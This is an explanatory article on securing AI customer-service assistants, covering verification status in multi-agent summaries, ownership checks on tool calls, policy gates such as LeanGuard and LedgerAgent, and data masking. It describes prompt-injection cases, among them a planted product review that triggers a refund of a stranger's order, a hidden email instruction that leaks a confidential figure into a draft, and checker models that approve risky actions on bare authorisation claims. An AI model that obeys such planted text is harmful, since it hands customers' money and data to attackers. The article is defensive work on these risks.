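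The model needs to read the status so that it can explain things to the customer. If a customer with only level 1 asks for a refund to a gift card, the assistant can tell them it will first send a code to their phone. The model's copy of the status may be out of date or garbled, but this can only lead to a confusing message, because the gate reads the original.

### When the word "unverified" gets lost

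Writing the verification status into the text that the model already reads would be simpler, but a summary can drop it. Many companies now pass work between several agents, with one planning an action, another summarising the plan, and a third storing notes for later. A checking model, a second language model that approves or refuses proposed actions, may see only the summary. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measures what happens when the summary keeps the claim that an action is authorised but drops the warning that nobody has verified it.

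Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be acceptable with real authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to an analytics dashboard, and 16 harmless ones for comparison. Eleven models acted as the checker, and each saw every action in four versions: with no claim of authorisation, with a claim marked "(UNVERIFIED)" and attributed to another agent, with the bare statement "this action is authorized", and with that statement marked as verified. Average approval rates for the risky actions differed between models, as the figures for five of them show.

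| Checking model | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |

Four of these models, and one other in the full set, clearly responded to the warning. Without it, they approved actions based on an unsupported claim of authorisation about as often as those based on a verified one. The remaining models mostly approved the action even with the warning. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the risky actions when nobody claimed authorisation, and 99% when somebody claimed it and the note was marked unverified.

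Hu then measured how often ordinary processing removes the warning, with no attacker involved. Five models that summarised the notes lost it entirely in 10–13% of 60 summaries, and the smallest model was responsible for most of the losses. Models that compressed notes for a memory store lost it in 36–90% of cases. In a complete chain of summariser, memory and checker, the approval rate for risky actions rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%, depending on the checker.

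The warning also did not help the checkers tell harmful actions from harmless ones. While it was visible, they refused between 47% and 100% of the harmless actions too. Once the chain had processed the notes, they refused none of them, but they were no longer cautious about harmful actions either.

With a stronger summariser, the wording of the warning survived 98% of the time, but two checkers still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries tended to state the authorisation first and add only at the end that verification was not available, so the warning was no longer clearly attached to the claim. Hu also told the checkers to refuse any action whose authorisation was merely asserted. This removed the effect in two Qwen models and increased it in a third, while Llama began to refuse many actions with verified authorisation.

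Putting the verification status in a data field is also not enough if models still rewrite the text that contains the field. When summarising, Qwen2.5-7B preserved the status at least 85% of the time in a field but at most 25% of the time in ordinary prose. Llama-3.1-8B preserved it 10% of the time in a field and 100% of the time in prose. A company that chose the format best suited to its current summariser could therefore lose the protection when it changed models.

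Most of the models in these tests are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may summarise more faithfully. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most recent of the eleven, showed the largest jump, because losing a warning most affects a checker that would have acted on it. The actions concern authorisation in general, and only some of them involve a customer's identity. But "this customer is verified" is the same sort of claim, and a model that reads it in a summary has no better way to check whether it is true.

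Hu concludes that systems should attach the verification status to the claim as structured data and that the checker should read it directly, but Hu did not build or test such a system. With the record described above, a summary can omit the word "unverified" without affecting the decision, because the gate does not use the summary to determine the status. Many models evidently treat a customer as verified when the summary omits that word, whereas the gate treats a customer with no record as unverified.

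### Fourteen voice agents on a billing line

In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) built something close to this for a simulated electricity company. Fourteen voice agents answered calls about bills and payments, with another voice model playing the customer. Each agent attempted 100 tasks three times, for a total of 4,200 calls, and each task included two to four requests. Some callers were angry, and some had a television on in the background.

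The agent asks for an account number, a full name, and either the last four digits of a card, a postal code or the amount of the last bill. It passes these to a verification tool, which compares them with the company's records and returns only whether they match and how many attempts remain. The model does not decide whether the details match. The check locks after three failures. Until the caller passes, the other account tools do not work and the records are closed, so the model can't look up the right answers. Afterwards, the tools use the verified account, even if the model supplies a different account number.

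Meyer and colleagues graded 3,635 calls on whether the agent kept to this restriction by using no account tool and disclosing no account information before verification. The agents did so in 99.0% of the calls, but made the correct account changes in only 54.8%. Among other mistakes, they sometimes missed a confirmed action when the caller moved on to the next request.

The tool code would have refused the models anyway, so the 99.0% doesn't measure their restraint. An agent that never verified the caller also passes if it disclosed nothing and didn't use the account tools. Testing how well the models obey the rule by themselves would require running the same calls without the block, but Meyer and colleagues gave every agent the same tools. The simulated callers were customers with bills to discuss, so the result is little evidence of how the system would handle impostors. It does show that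 agents that make many mistakes in the rest of the call can work behind a fixed check without getting past it.

Because speech recognition often misspells names, the verification tool used Soundex, a method that matches names that sound alike. With exact matching, 1,027 of the 4,200 calls, about a quarter, would have failed verification. But the tool could also accept a different name that sounded similar, and it could reject "Kamila" for "Camila" because Soundex always keeps the first letter of a name. It made these mistakes consistently, whichever model handled the call.

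## Resource ownership: checking whose record a tool call touches

The electricity company's tools used the verified caller's account even when the model supplied a different number. The shop needs the same protection for its orders. Once the customer with the cracked coffee grinder has logged in, they may ask for refunds only on their own orders. Engineers call this check object-level authorization. It tests whether a person may take an action on a particular record, which permission to use a tool doesn't establish.

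*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes agent software that lacks an ownership check. The software controls which tools an agent has, such as a refund tool. But if it accepts any well-formed amount and destination, it lets a model that reads untrusted text decide how much to refund and where to send the money.

The mistake is older than AI assistants. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* describes an attacker who changes "shop1" to "shop2" in the web address /api/shop1/financial_info and receives another shop's finances because the server never checks who is asking. The problem is worse when records are numbered consecutively, because the attacker can count through them. With an assistant, typing a stranger's order number into the chat may be enough to retrieve that person's order.

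### The refund tool, written twice

Suppose the customer is number 207 and their order is 8812. Order 8821 belongs to customer 311. Here are two versions of the refund tool, without the checks on amount and approval:

```
# Version 1: the model writes all three values
refund(customer, order, amount):
    row = find in orders where id = order and owner = customer
    if there is no row: return "no such order"
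    send amount to the card that paid for row

# Version 2: the model writes only the order and the amount
refund(order, amount):
    customer = session.customer      # set at login
    row = find in orders where id = order and owner = customer
    if there is no row: return "no such order"
    send amount to the card that paid for row
```

The database query is the same in both, and both appear to check ownership. They differ only in where the customer number comes from.

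| What the model writes | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The right order, 8812 (and customer 207) | Refunds it | Refunds it |
| 8821 by mistake (and customer 207) | Refuses | Refuses |
| 8821 (and customer 311) | Refunds a stranger's order | Refuses, because the session still belongs to 207 |
| 8790, another order of customer 207's | Refunds the wrong order | Refunds the wrong order |

The case in the third row can happen without an attacker. The customer mistypes the number, the model looks up 8821, and the record lists 311 as the owner. The refund tool requires a customer number, so the model copies the one it has just read. Version 1 then issues the refund because the two numbers match.

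A customer can also cause this on purpose. Customer 311 could write a product review containing an instruction to refund order 8821 for customer 311. If the assistant opens that review while helping somebody else, the model may follow the instruction, and customer 311 gets the money and keeps the goods.

Version 2 gives the model no field for a customer number. An injected instruction can still refer to another of the customer's own orders, as in the last row, so the shop also needs its other checks. Every tool that takes an order number has to work this way, including the one that only looks orders up, because an order record contains a name and address. Each tool should also give the same answer for an order that doesn't exist as for one that belongs to somebody else, so that nobody can use the answers to find out which order numbers are real.

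### Five weeks of exposure at Asana

Asana, which makes project management software, had a fault of this kind in 2025. On 1 May it released a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for assistants to find and call other software's tools. According to UpGuard (2025), the server had a bug, apparently from the start, that could expose one organisation's data to users at another. Asana found the bug on 4 June, took the server offline and fixed the code. It notified customers on 16 June.

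In SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025), Lee Neely, an editor at the newsletter, attributes the bug to "incomplete access control enforcement" and writes that users could reach other customers' data, but only of the types they were allowed to access. If he is right, the server checked what type of object a user could open but not which customer it belonged to.

A bug at Asana left customer data open to other customers for about five weeks, but UpGuard reports no indication that anyone exploited the bug or viewed the data. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* therefore slightly overstates the incident when it describes the platform as leaking data for a month. Asana did ask customers to check what they had obtained through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs, so it evidently couldn't rule out that someone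 had seen another customer's data.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that a model malfunctioned. An employee could have asked an assistant an ordinary question about overdue tasks and received another company's tasks. The assistant might then have mixed them into a summary, where they would be hard to spot, so Neely told administrators to review AI-generated summaries and answers as well as the access logs.

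### Ownership rules in LeanGuard

A shop with three tools can write Version 2 by hand for each, but with forty, somebody will probably forget one. It helps to put all the ownership rules in one gate, where a reviewer can read them. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gate, built with Lean 4, a programming language that also lets people write mathematical proofs about a program and have the computer check them.

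When the model proposes to exchange an item, an adapter (the software that connects the gate to the shop's systems) reads the current order, including its owner, from the database. The rule `retail.order_owner` then checks whether the order belongs to the authenticated customer. Text in a tool result never counts as evidence, so an injected note claiming the customer has approved the exchange has no effect.

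A policy in LeanGuard has three kinds of rule. A permit marks a call as belonging to an allowed class, and LeanGuard refuses any call without one. A requirement, such as retail.order_owner, must hold as well. A forbid blocks the call whatever else is true. If P, R and F are the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to a call, and c is the call together with the facts from the database and the history so far, then LeanGuard allows the call exactly when

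$$\bigvee_{p \in P} p(c) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{r \in R} r(c) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{f \in F} \neg f(c) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{ErrorFree}(c).$$

LeanGuard allows a tool call when at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds, and it could evaluate all of them without an error. The last condition matters for ownership. Without it, an order with no recorded owner would satisfy a rule that the owner must not be a different customer, and anyone could claim that order. LeanGuard treats the missing owner as an error and refuses the call.

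Rules can also depend on earlier events. For example, the retail policy requires the agent to read an order's status before changing the order. LeanGuard can restrict such a rule to events about the same order, so reading one order's status doesn't entitle the agent to change another order.

Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard's code applies these rules correctly for every policy and every history. The proof rules out a bug in the evaluator, but it doesn't cover the choice of rules. If an engineer adds a new tool to the permit and forgets to require ownership, LeanGuard will let the tool reach anybody's records, and the proof will still be valid. The guarantee also assumes that the adapter accurately reports what is in the database and, as with any gate, that no call bypasses it.

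The Lean policies for τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom tasks contain 45 rules covering 43 tools, in 583 lines. Software drafted them from the written policies, and people corrected the drafts. A careful reviewer could read them in a day or so and check each tool for an ownership rule.

### What LeanGuard stopped, and what it cost

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 τ²-bench tasks. Each model ran the tasks without LeanGuard, with LeanGuard returning only a refusal, and with LeanGuard returning a refusal that named the failed rule and included a hint.

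The unguarded agents made at least 33 changes that the policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. The guarded agents necessarily made none, because LeanGuard passes on only the calls it allows. A language model that judged the conversations against the full written policy flagged 9.7% of them without LeanGuard and 6.5% with LeanGuard and hints. This measure is rougher. For example, the judge objected to 18 activations of phone roaming that LeanGuard had allowed because the simulator reported the line as abroad.

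Across the two guarded versions, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, 268 of which concerned something the customer did not own. The 268 is not a count of prevented thefts, because an agent often repeats a call after a refusal, and none of the 33 forbidden changes in the unguarded runs broke an ownership rule. Most of those changes were made too early or to a record in the wrong state. As in the billing calls, the simulated customers mostly want help with their own affairs, so the result is little evidence of what would happen under attack.

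Average task success fell from 72.7% without LeanGuard to 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with hints. Sankar and colleagues report that the average drop with hints is not statistically significant, but in retail, success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with hints. A repeat with one model and four runs per task found a larger retail drop, from 86.9% to 75.0%.

Ownership checks probably caused little of this. In retail, calls failed the ownership rules 25 times, but they failed a rule allowing one modification per order 158 times. That rule is stricter than τ²-bench's own policy. A company that adopts a gate like this should review refusals rule by rule, because an average doesn't show which rule is causing the lost sales.

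Hints helped most when the agent could do something about the refusal, such as asking the customer to confirm. Sankar and colleagues also replayed the refusals and used Lean to search for a nearby call that the policy would allow. It found one for 64 of 65 refused returns, usually by sending the refund to the original payment method. The search never tried other order numbers, and it shouldn't. Software can find an order the customer owns but can't tell whether it is the one they meant, so the assistant has to ask.

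### Sessions that can only read

To test attacks, Sankar and colleagues used DTap, in which someone tries to make an agent do harm, either by asking it directly or by planting instructions in material it reads. They gave each session permission to read the customer's own records and public data, but not to change anything.

With LeanGuard, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of planted instructions fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. The success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5% overall and to zero in travel, finance and legal work. About half of the ordinary tasks that no longer succeeded were medical ones in which LeanGuard blocked patient registration, and most of the others needed a change that the session wasn't authorized to make.

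The telecom tasks rarely required the assistant to change anything. Success on ordinary tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A phone company could therefore give customers an assistant that explains their bills, restrict it to reading their own records, and see almost no drop in ordinary success. The shop can't do this if it wants the assistant to give refunds.

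These results don't isolate the effect of ownership, because the sessions couldn't change even the customer's own records. None of the attacks that still succeeded changed any data. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a request for passport details under a false pretext, and a check on tool calls doesn't affect what the agent writes.

### LedgerAgent: keeping the facts in one place

LeanGuard fetches the facts from the database for each call, whereas an ordinary agent has to find them in its prompt each time it acts. After a long chat about four orders, the agent may use an out-of-date status or an item number from the wrong order.

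*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a ledger, a separate record of what it has looked up. Ordinary code stores each successful lookup at a fixed address, such as orders.1234, and adds the whole ledger to the prompt before every reply. No model summarises the facts, so no field can be lost in a summary. After a record changes, the agent has to read it again before the ledger shows the new state.

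Before any call that changes data runs, fixed checks compare it with the ledger. Of the 28 checks, 12 are for retail, and one of those tests whether the order belongs to the authenticated user. In one retail conversation, a simulated customer called Chen Silva wanted to return a $989.70 tablet and have the money refunded to a Mastercard. Both the order and the card were Silva's, so the ownership checks passed. But Silva had paid with a gift card, and the shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Another check caught this, the agent explained the rule, and Silva accepted a refund to the gift card.

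Uddin and colleagues compared LedgerAgent with an ordinary agent that was identical except that it had to recover the facts from the conversation. Each model tried every task four times. Each pair of figures in the table lists the ordinary agent first and LedgerAgent second.

| Model | Retail, one attempt | Retail, all four | Telecom, one attempt | Telecom, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 57.5% → 70.6% | 24.6% → 41.2% | 90.8% → 76.5% | 71.9% → 64.0% |
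| GLM-5 | 61.0% → 67.1% | 26.3% → 35.1% | 80.3% → 75.9% | 50.9% → 62.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 33.6% → 58.1% | 7.0% → 21.1% | 81.8% → 74.8% | 53.5% → 58.8% |

The retail gains are large, and the airline results improved for all three models too. In telecom, all three did worse on a single attempt. Almost all the remaining telecom failures were missed actions, such as never calling a tool that the task required, and a check that only refuses calls can't prevent those.

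Much of the benefit may come from showing the model the facts clearly. On a small set of 20 telehealth tasks, LedgerAgent had the ledger but no checks, and single-attempt success still rose for all three models. In a shop, the ledger also helps with questions that no ownership check can settle, such as which of two orders a customer means.

However, LedgerAgent does not fully protect other people's records. It checks only calls that change data, so an agent can still open a stranger's order and reveal the address. It also compares the record's owner with the customer profile that the agent has looked up. In an airline conversation that Uddin and colleagues print, the customer gave her user ID in the chat. A stranger who knew that ID could probably have passed the same check, which would repeat the error in Version 1. A company that wants to use the ledger should therefore build its lookup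 tools like Version 2.

### Shared accounts, delegates and managers

Every order discussed so far has had one owner. Sankar and colleagues excluded 11 of DTap's telecom cases because the orders in them had no single known owner, but a company still has to serve customers with such orders.

If a couple shares one login at the shop, either can ask the assistant what the other has ordered for a birthday, and the ownership check will pass because both use the same customer account. The model shouldn't try to guess from the writing which of them is typing. The shop has to decide whether an order belongs to the account or to a person, and if it chooses the person, it has to offer separate logins. When two people own a record, such as a joint phone contract, the database should list both, and the check should accept either. The company also has to decide beforehand which actions, perhaps including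 cancellation, need both owners' approval.

Delegates are harder to check because their right to act comes from somebody else. A daughter who looks after her father's phone contract may tell the assistant that he asked her to change it, but the model can't verify this. Her father should record the permission himself, in his account settings or with help from staff, and the gate should check that record. The permissions that LeanGuard uses on DTap have a suitable form. Each specifies a person, a record, an operation, a maximum amount and a period of validity, and the call has to match exactly. The father chooses what to delegate, within the limits the company sets. If the daughter has a power of attorney instead, a trained employee should examine it.

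A manager who acts for staff has a recorded right to do so, but that right covers many people. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) analyses the usual check. Let E(p) be the set of accounts that person p is entitled to use, and let t be the account named in the tool call. The software allows the call if t is in E(p). This is as safe as Version 2 for a customer with one account, but for a manager with forty staff, the check passes for all forty accounts. An instruction hidden in one employee's expense claim could lead the model to approve a different employee's claim, and the software would allow it because the manager is entitled to act for both. *The Stochastic Deputy* makes the same point about somebody who runs many properties, noting that an agent under an attacker's control can reach every one.

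The software should narrow the set of records before the model starts work. The manager opens Priya's claim on an ordinary screen, the software records that choice in the session, and the approval tool can act only on that claim until she opens another. For requests about the whole team, such as who still has leave to take this year, the company could let the assistant read all forty records but still require the manager to select one before the assistant changes it. HR should decide which employees each manager may act for, and the manager should choose among them.

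*ToolFence* (2026) describes a more flexible method for tasks with several steps. It requires some values in a tool call to come from a named field in the result of an earlier call, and lets the agent choose others freely. For example, a claim number would have to come from the claim that the manager opened, but the agent could write any comment. A separate model call works out these restrictions from the manager's request before the agent reads any untrusted material. An injected instruction therefore can't influence them, though the model may still misunderstand the request.

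### When the recorded owner is wrong

Ownership data can also be wrong. A customer may have placed an order as a guest and opened an account later. The shop may have merged two accounts under the wrong name, or an employee may have changed teams while the HR system still lists the old manager. A fixed check repeats the error every time: it refuses the real owner, however good their evidence, and gives the wrong person access.

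The assistant may be the first to notice that a record may name the wrong owner, for instance when a customer can give the exact contents and delivery date of an order that the database assigns to somebody else. The assistant should not correct the record itself, because a model that can change the owner of an order can pass every ownership check in the shop, and so can anyone who persuades it. Instead, it should open a case with the order number and the customer's explanation. An employee responsible for customer records can then compare the explanation with the payment details, which the customer can't change through the conversation, and correct the owner. If the customer can't wait, a supervisor can issue the refund under their own authority.

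## Data masking: keeping text from the model that a user may not see

An ownership check determines whether a tool may open a record. But once the record's text is in the prompt, the model can repeat any part of it to whoever reads the answer, and a rule in the prompt such as "never reveal salaries" can't guarantee that it won't. Data masking is more reliable because it removes or replaces protected values before the model or the user receives them.

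Suppose Ana and Ben are planning their company's move to a new office, and an assistant answers their questions from the company's files. Both may read document 2, the floor plan, and document 3, the moving schedule. Only Ana may read document 1, a pay review, and only Ben may read document 4, a lawyer's letter about the old lease.

Many assistants find such files through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches the files for passages close in meaning to the question and adds the best matches to the prompt. The model then writes its answer. The company can withhold text at three points in this process.

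### Before the search, before the prompt, after the answer

| Point | What the software does when Ana asks | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Before retrieval | Searches only documents 1, 2 and 3 | Anything in those documents, including a secret that a colleague pasted into the schedule |
| Before text enters the prompt | Searches all four, then discards document 4 or blanks out passages | The title of document 4, if the assistant lists it as a source |
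| After the model answers | Scans the answer for protected text | Anything the model has reworded, or has already sent somewhere in a tool call |

Restricting the search to text the user may see is the cleanest option, because forbidden text then can't take up places in the results. If the software searches everything and keeps the ten best matches, eight of them may be forbidden, which leaves the assistant with two passages even if the eleventh would have answered the question. But a search index may hold an old copy of the permissions, so the software should check the current ones before it adds anything to the prompt. It can also mask one paragraph of a document that Ana may otherwise read at that point.

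A scan of the finished answer can catch a card number, but it is much worse at catching a paraphrase. A sentence such as "the company's position on the old lease looks weak" may share no phrase with the lawyer's letter it came from, which the user may not see.

Masking does not prevent inference. If the assistant tells Ana that the average salary in her two-person team is $52,000, and she earns $48,000, she can work out that her colleague earns $56,000, even though the software masked both salaries. The company can refuse averages for small groups, but only if someone anticipates the problem and adds that rule.

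### An answer with two readers

The usual check uses the permissions of the person who asks. For example, Microsoft's documentation says that a prompt in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, runs with the rights of the user who starts it. This works if that user is the only reader. But if Ana asks the assistant to improve a page she shares with Ben, it may draw on a pay review that Ben isn't allowed to see, and Ben will read the result.

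Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, propose a stricter rule. Everyone involved in an interaction must have permission to see any content that the system uses in training, retrieval or generation. If A(u) is the set of documents that user u may read, and U is the set of people involved, the assistant may use only

$$\bigcap_{u \in U} A(u).$$

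For Ana and Ben, the intersection is {1, 2, 3} ∩ {2, 3, 4} = {2, 3}, so an answer for both of them may draw only on the floor plan and the schedule.

Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft demonstrate the danger with an email assistant. An attacker who can only send email to an employee hides an instruction in an ordinary message. When she asks the assistant to draft a reply, the software retrieves a confidential figure from her mailbox, and the model includes it in the draft, disguised as a harmless detail. She reads the draft, sees nothing wrong and sends it. The assistant is a confused deputy, because it uses the employee's access to serve the attacker. The same thing can happen in a shared document. The paper gives no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work on a current model.

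Under the proposed rule, the software would not have retrieved the figure, because the recipient couldn't read it. It then wouldn't have mattered whether the model obeyed the hidden instruction. The assistant has to ask for the employee's consent before using anything the recipient can't see, and an assistant that sends mail unsupervised has to leave such material out. The request for consent should name the document, because in the demonstration the employee approved the draft without noticing the figure.

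Bhatt and colleagues call the other defences "probabilistic", meaning they stop an attack only some of the time. Software that scans incoming text for hidden instructions can miss them, partly because a manager might make the same request for honest reasons. Output filters miss disguised values and have no information about what the recipient may read. Another approach fixes the assistant's plan before it reads any untrusted text, but the attack fits the plan because the employee herself asked for a reply based on her mailbox.

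Administrators can also keep emails from outside the company out of Copilot's source material (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*). The setting, in preview in August, is off by default. It would exclude the attacker's message in this example, but presumably also make the assistant less useful for answering customers and suppliers.

### Choosing documents to train on

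Some companies also fine-tune a model, continuing its training on their own documents. This creates a harder problem, because the model may later reproduce or paraphrase those documents, and a search filter cannot remove one from what the model has learned. A person may therefore use the model only if they may read every document in the fine-tuning set.

Bhatt and colleagues treat the choice of documents as a problem about a graph. Put the people on one side and the documents on the other, and draw a line wherever a person may read a document. A biclique is a set of people and a set of documents in which every person has a line to every document. Any biclique is safe, since the company can train on its documents and give the model to its people. Ana and Ben's files contain three that nobody can enlarge:

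| People | Documents | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| Ana and Ben | 2, 3 | 4 |

Adding users generally leaves fewer files that a model can learn from, because every user must be allowed to read them. A model for the entire company could learn only from files that everybody may read, and these may contain little worth learning. If an administrator names the users, the software can go through the files once and keep those that all the users may read. Otherwise, it can look for the largest biclique, meaning the group of users and files with the most user-file pairs in which every user may read every file. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case.

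The paper's shortcut starts from the existing access lists. Document 1 lists Ana, document 4 lists Ben, and documents 2 and 3 list both. For each distinct list, the software collects all the documents that everyone on it may read, then adds anybody else who may read all of those documents. It drops results with too few people or documents, then picks the one with the largest number of people times documents. Here that is Ana and Ben with documents 2 and 3, which gives 2 × 2 = 4. The shortcut suits companies where a few lists govern most of the files. It counts every document equally, though a lawyer's letter may be worth more than ten floor plans. Bhatt and colleagues suggest weighting the documents as a later extension.

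They also considered differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the model. It still allows some leakage, and a company secret is often spread over hundreds of related records. They argue that protecting all of those records together would make the model perform too poorly to be usable.

### Permissions that change after training

Microsoft offers a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on company files. According to Microsoft's guide, the person building the model chooses files and the groups of employees who will use the model. The software leaves out any file that those groups can't read and suggests other groups that would let it include more files. Only members of the chosen groups can use the finished model.

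Permissions can change after a model is trained. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, Copilot Tuning copies the files at the time of training and records who may read them then. The copy doesn't change when the originals do, and the originals' data protection rules don't apply to it. The owner of a tuned assistant can change who uses it at any time. Microsoft's launch announcement promises an automatic check that the people who can use a model can also read its training data, but the administrators' guide doesn't say whether the check runs again after such a change. A company should test this before relying on the check.

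If Ana loses access to the moving schedule, a search filter can exclude it from her next question. If the model was fine-tuned on the schedule, the company has to revoke her access to the model or retrain it without the schedule. Microsoft also requires retraining when someone whose data is in the model makes a valid deletion request under European privacy law. Fine-tuning is therefore a poor choice for material whose readers change often.

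### Confidential emails in Copilot

A correct rule does not protect data if the code that applies it is wrong, as Microsoft's customers found in early 2026. Companies can put a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" on a file or email and set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from processing items with that label, even for users who are allowed to read them.

For some weeks, Copilot Chat summarized labelled emails that it should have excluded. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory of 3 February, which attributes the fault to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. The Stack reports that Microsoft found the cause and began to deploy a fix within three hours of logging the fault, but was still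 monitoring the rollout on 19 February. Microsoft hasn't disclosed when the defect first appeared or how many organizations it affected, according to TechInformed.

Microsoft confirmed the fault to ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) and said that it gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". This is plausible because the users had written the affected emails themselves. The permission check still worked when the label check failed, which is a good reason to have both. But the statement doesn't cover the possibility that a user pasted a summary into a shared document and passed on confidential text without realising where it came from.

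A simple test could have found the fault. A tester can put a labelled message in each mail folder and ask Copilot about it after every release. Office365ITPros ran a similar test after the fix arrived, using a message about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

Even that correct refusal confirms that the message exists. According to Microsoft's documentation, blocked items can still appear among an answer's sources. This is harmless when the reader wrote the email, but other readers could learn most of what they would want to know from a title such as "Leeds office: redundancies".

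By design, the rule also doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025. Microsoft (2026) has extended it to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever a company stores them; it previously covered only files in Microsoft's online storage. A label does nothing without a rule that acts on it, and Bertram (2026) warns in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* that a file can be labeled "Highly Confidential" when no such rule exists for Copilot.

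Summaries need labels too. Kusenberg (2026) reports in *Copilot Created the Document* that since July, a file that Copilot generates has inherited the highest label among its sources. He had Copilot turn a confidential conversation about an invented acquisition into a Word report, and the report was marked "Highly Confidential" without any action from him. The label depends on the text's sources rather than on a fresh reading of it. In Hu's experiments, by contrast, the word "unverified" survived only if a model repeated it.

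### Card numbers and other single fields

Often the user may see a record but the model doesn't need all of it. For the refund on the coffee grinder, the shop's assistant needs to know which card paid, but not the card number. The software can change such fields before it adds the record to the prompt:

| Method | In the database | In the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | The customer's phone number | [PHONE_1] |
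| Partial value | The full card number | Card ending 4417 |
| Token | The payment method | card_A7 |
| Derived fact | Date of birth | Over 18: yes |

With a placeholder, the model can write "we'll call you on [PHONE_1]", and the software inserts the number when it sends the message. The same number should get the same placeholder throughout the conversation so that the model can check whether two orders have the same contact. The software must also check who will receive the message before it fills anything in. Otherwise, an injected instruction could make the model address a message full of placeholders to a stranger, and the software would fill in the real data.

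Showing the last four digits of a card lets the customer recognise it, but the billing agents that Meyer and colleagues tested accepted those digits as part of a caller's proof of identity. An assistant that reads them out to an unverified caller gives that caller part of the proof the company asks for. Engineers therefore need to know what other systems accept as proof of identity before they decide which part of a value is safe to show.

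A token is an identifier that stands for a value held elsewhere. The model writes refund(order=8812, amount=120, to=card_A7), and the payment processor looks up the real card. The card number never appears in the prompt or the log, so nobody can steal it from them. The model could still pick the token for the wrong card, so the refund tool has to check that card_A7 paid for order 8812, just as it checks who owns the order.

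The derived fact is often the most useful. An assistant that only has to decide whether somebody may buy wine doesn't need a date of birth, because ordinary software can calculate the person's age. With all these methods, the model can't detect problems in a value it doesn't have, such as a missing digit in a phone number, so the software that stores the number should check its format.

### Loose permissions and thinner answers

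A filter that relies on recorded permissions doesn't help when those permissions are too generous, as they are in many companies. An employee may have shared a folder of salary reviews with the whole company by mistake years ago, and nobody noticed because nobody knew where it was. An assistant that searches everything a user may read will find it in seconds. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 report of Copilot customers who discovered that it could let staff read HR documents and the chief executive's emails.

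To prepare for Copilot, Microsoft tells administrators to look for overshared content and clean up unused sites. They can also hide whole sites from Copilot while they correct the permissions, which seems wise for HR and legal files. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that companies must find and repair wrong access lists. Their paper came out of Microsoft Research's *FineACL* project (2026), which now also studies attacks that exploit such mistakes.

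Strict permissions create the opposite problem, because each additional reader can only shrink the set of usable documents. In a meeting of ten people, the newest employee or an outside contractor may reduce it to almost nothing. For an outsider with no access to a company's tuned models, Bhatt and colleagues would fall back on a general public model. They acknowledge the trade-off between the number of users and the number of training documents, but they don't measure how much worse the answers get.

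An answer that leaves out masked text can be wrong as well as incomplete. Suppose Ben has a letter, which Ana may not see, saying that the company must leave the old office a month early. An assistant that writes for both of them can't use the letter, so it will confidently give the date in the schedule. Mentioning that other relevant documents exist would help, but it would also tell Ana that Ben has something she can't see. For most files, the assistant should say only which documents it used, in this case the floor plan and the schedule. Ben can then notice that the letter is missing and decide whether to tell Ana about it.

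### Personal data in free text

Field masking works when the software knows where a value is. A rule that hides the phone column doesn't help with a delivery note that reads "leave it with Mrs Okafor at number 12, she's home all day since her operation". The note contains a neighbour's name, address and health information, but no database column indicates this.

Ordinary software can find some of the text that needs masking. Card numbers, for example, have a fixed range of lengths and a check digit, so a program can recognise most of them. Microsoft's data loss prevention (DLP) rules can detect card and passport numbers that a user types into a Copilot prompt and block the reply, though they don't scan files the user uploads with the prompt. Pattern matching can't recognise a phrase like "since her operation" as personal, so the company needs a model to read the sentence and mark the personal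 parts, and the model will make mistakes.

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check with a 95% catch rate still lets through one case in twenty. It makes this point about invented facts, but the arithmetic is the same for personal data. If a shop handles 10,000 delivery notes a month with one private detail in each, a detector with that catch rate would miss 500 details a month. If each note contains three details and the misses are independent, the detector finds all three in only 86% of notes (0.95³).

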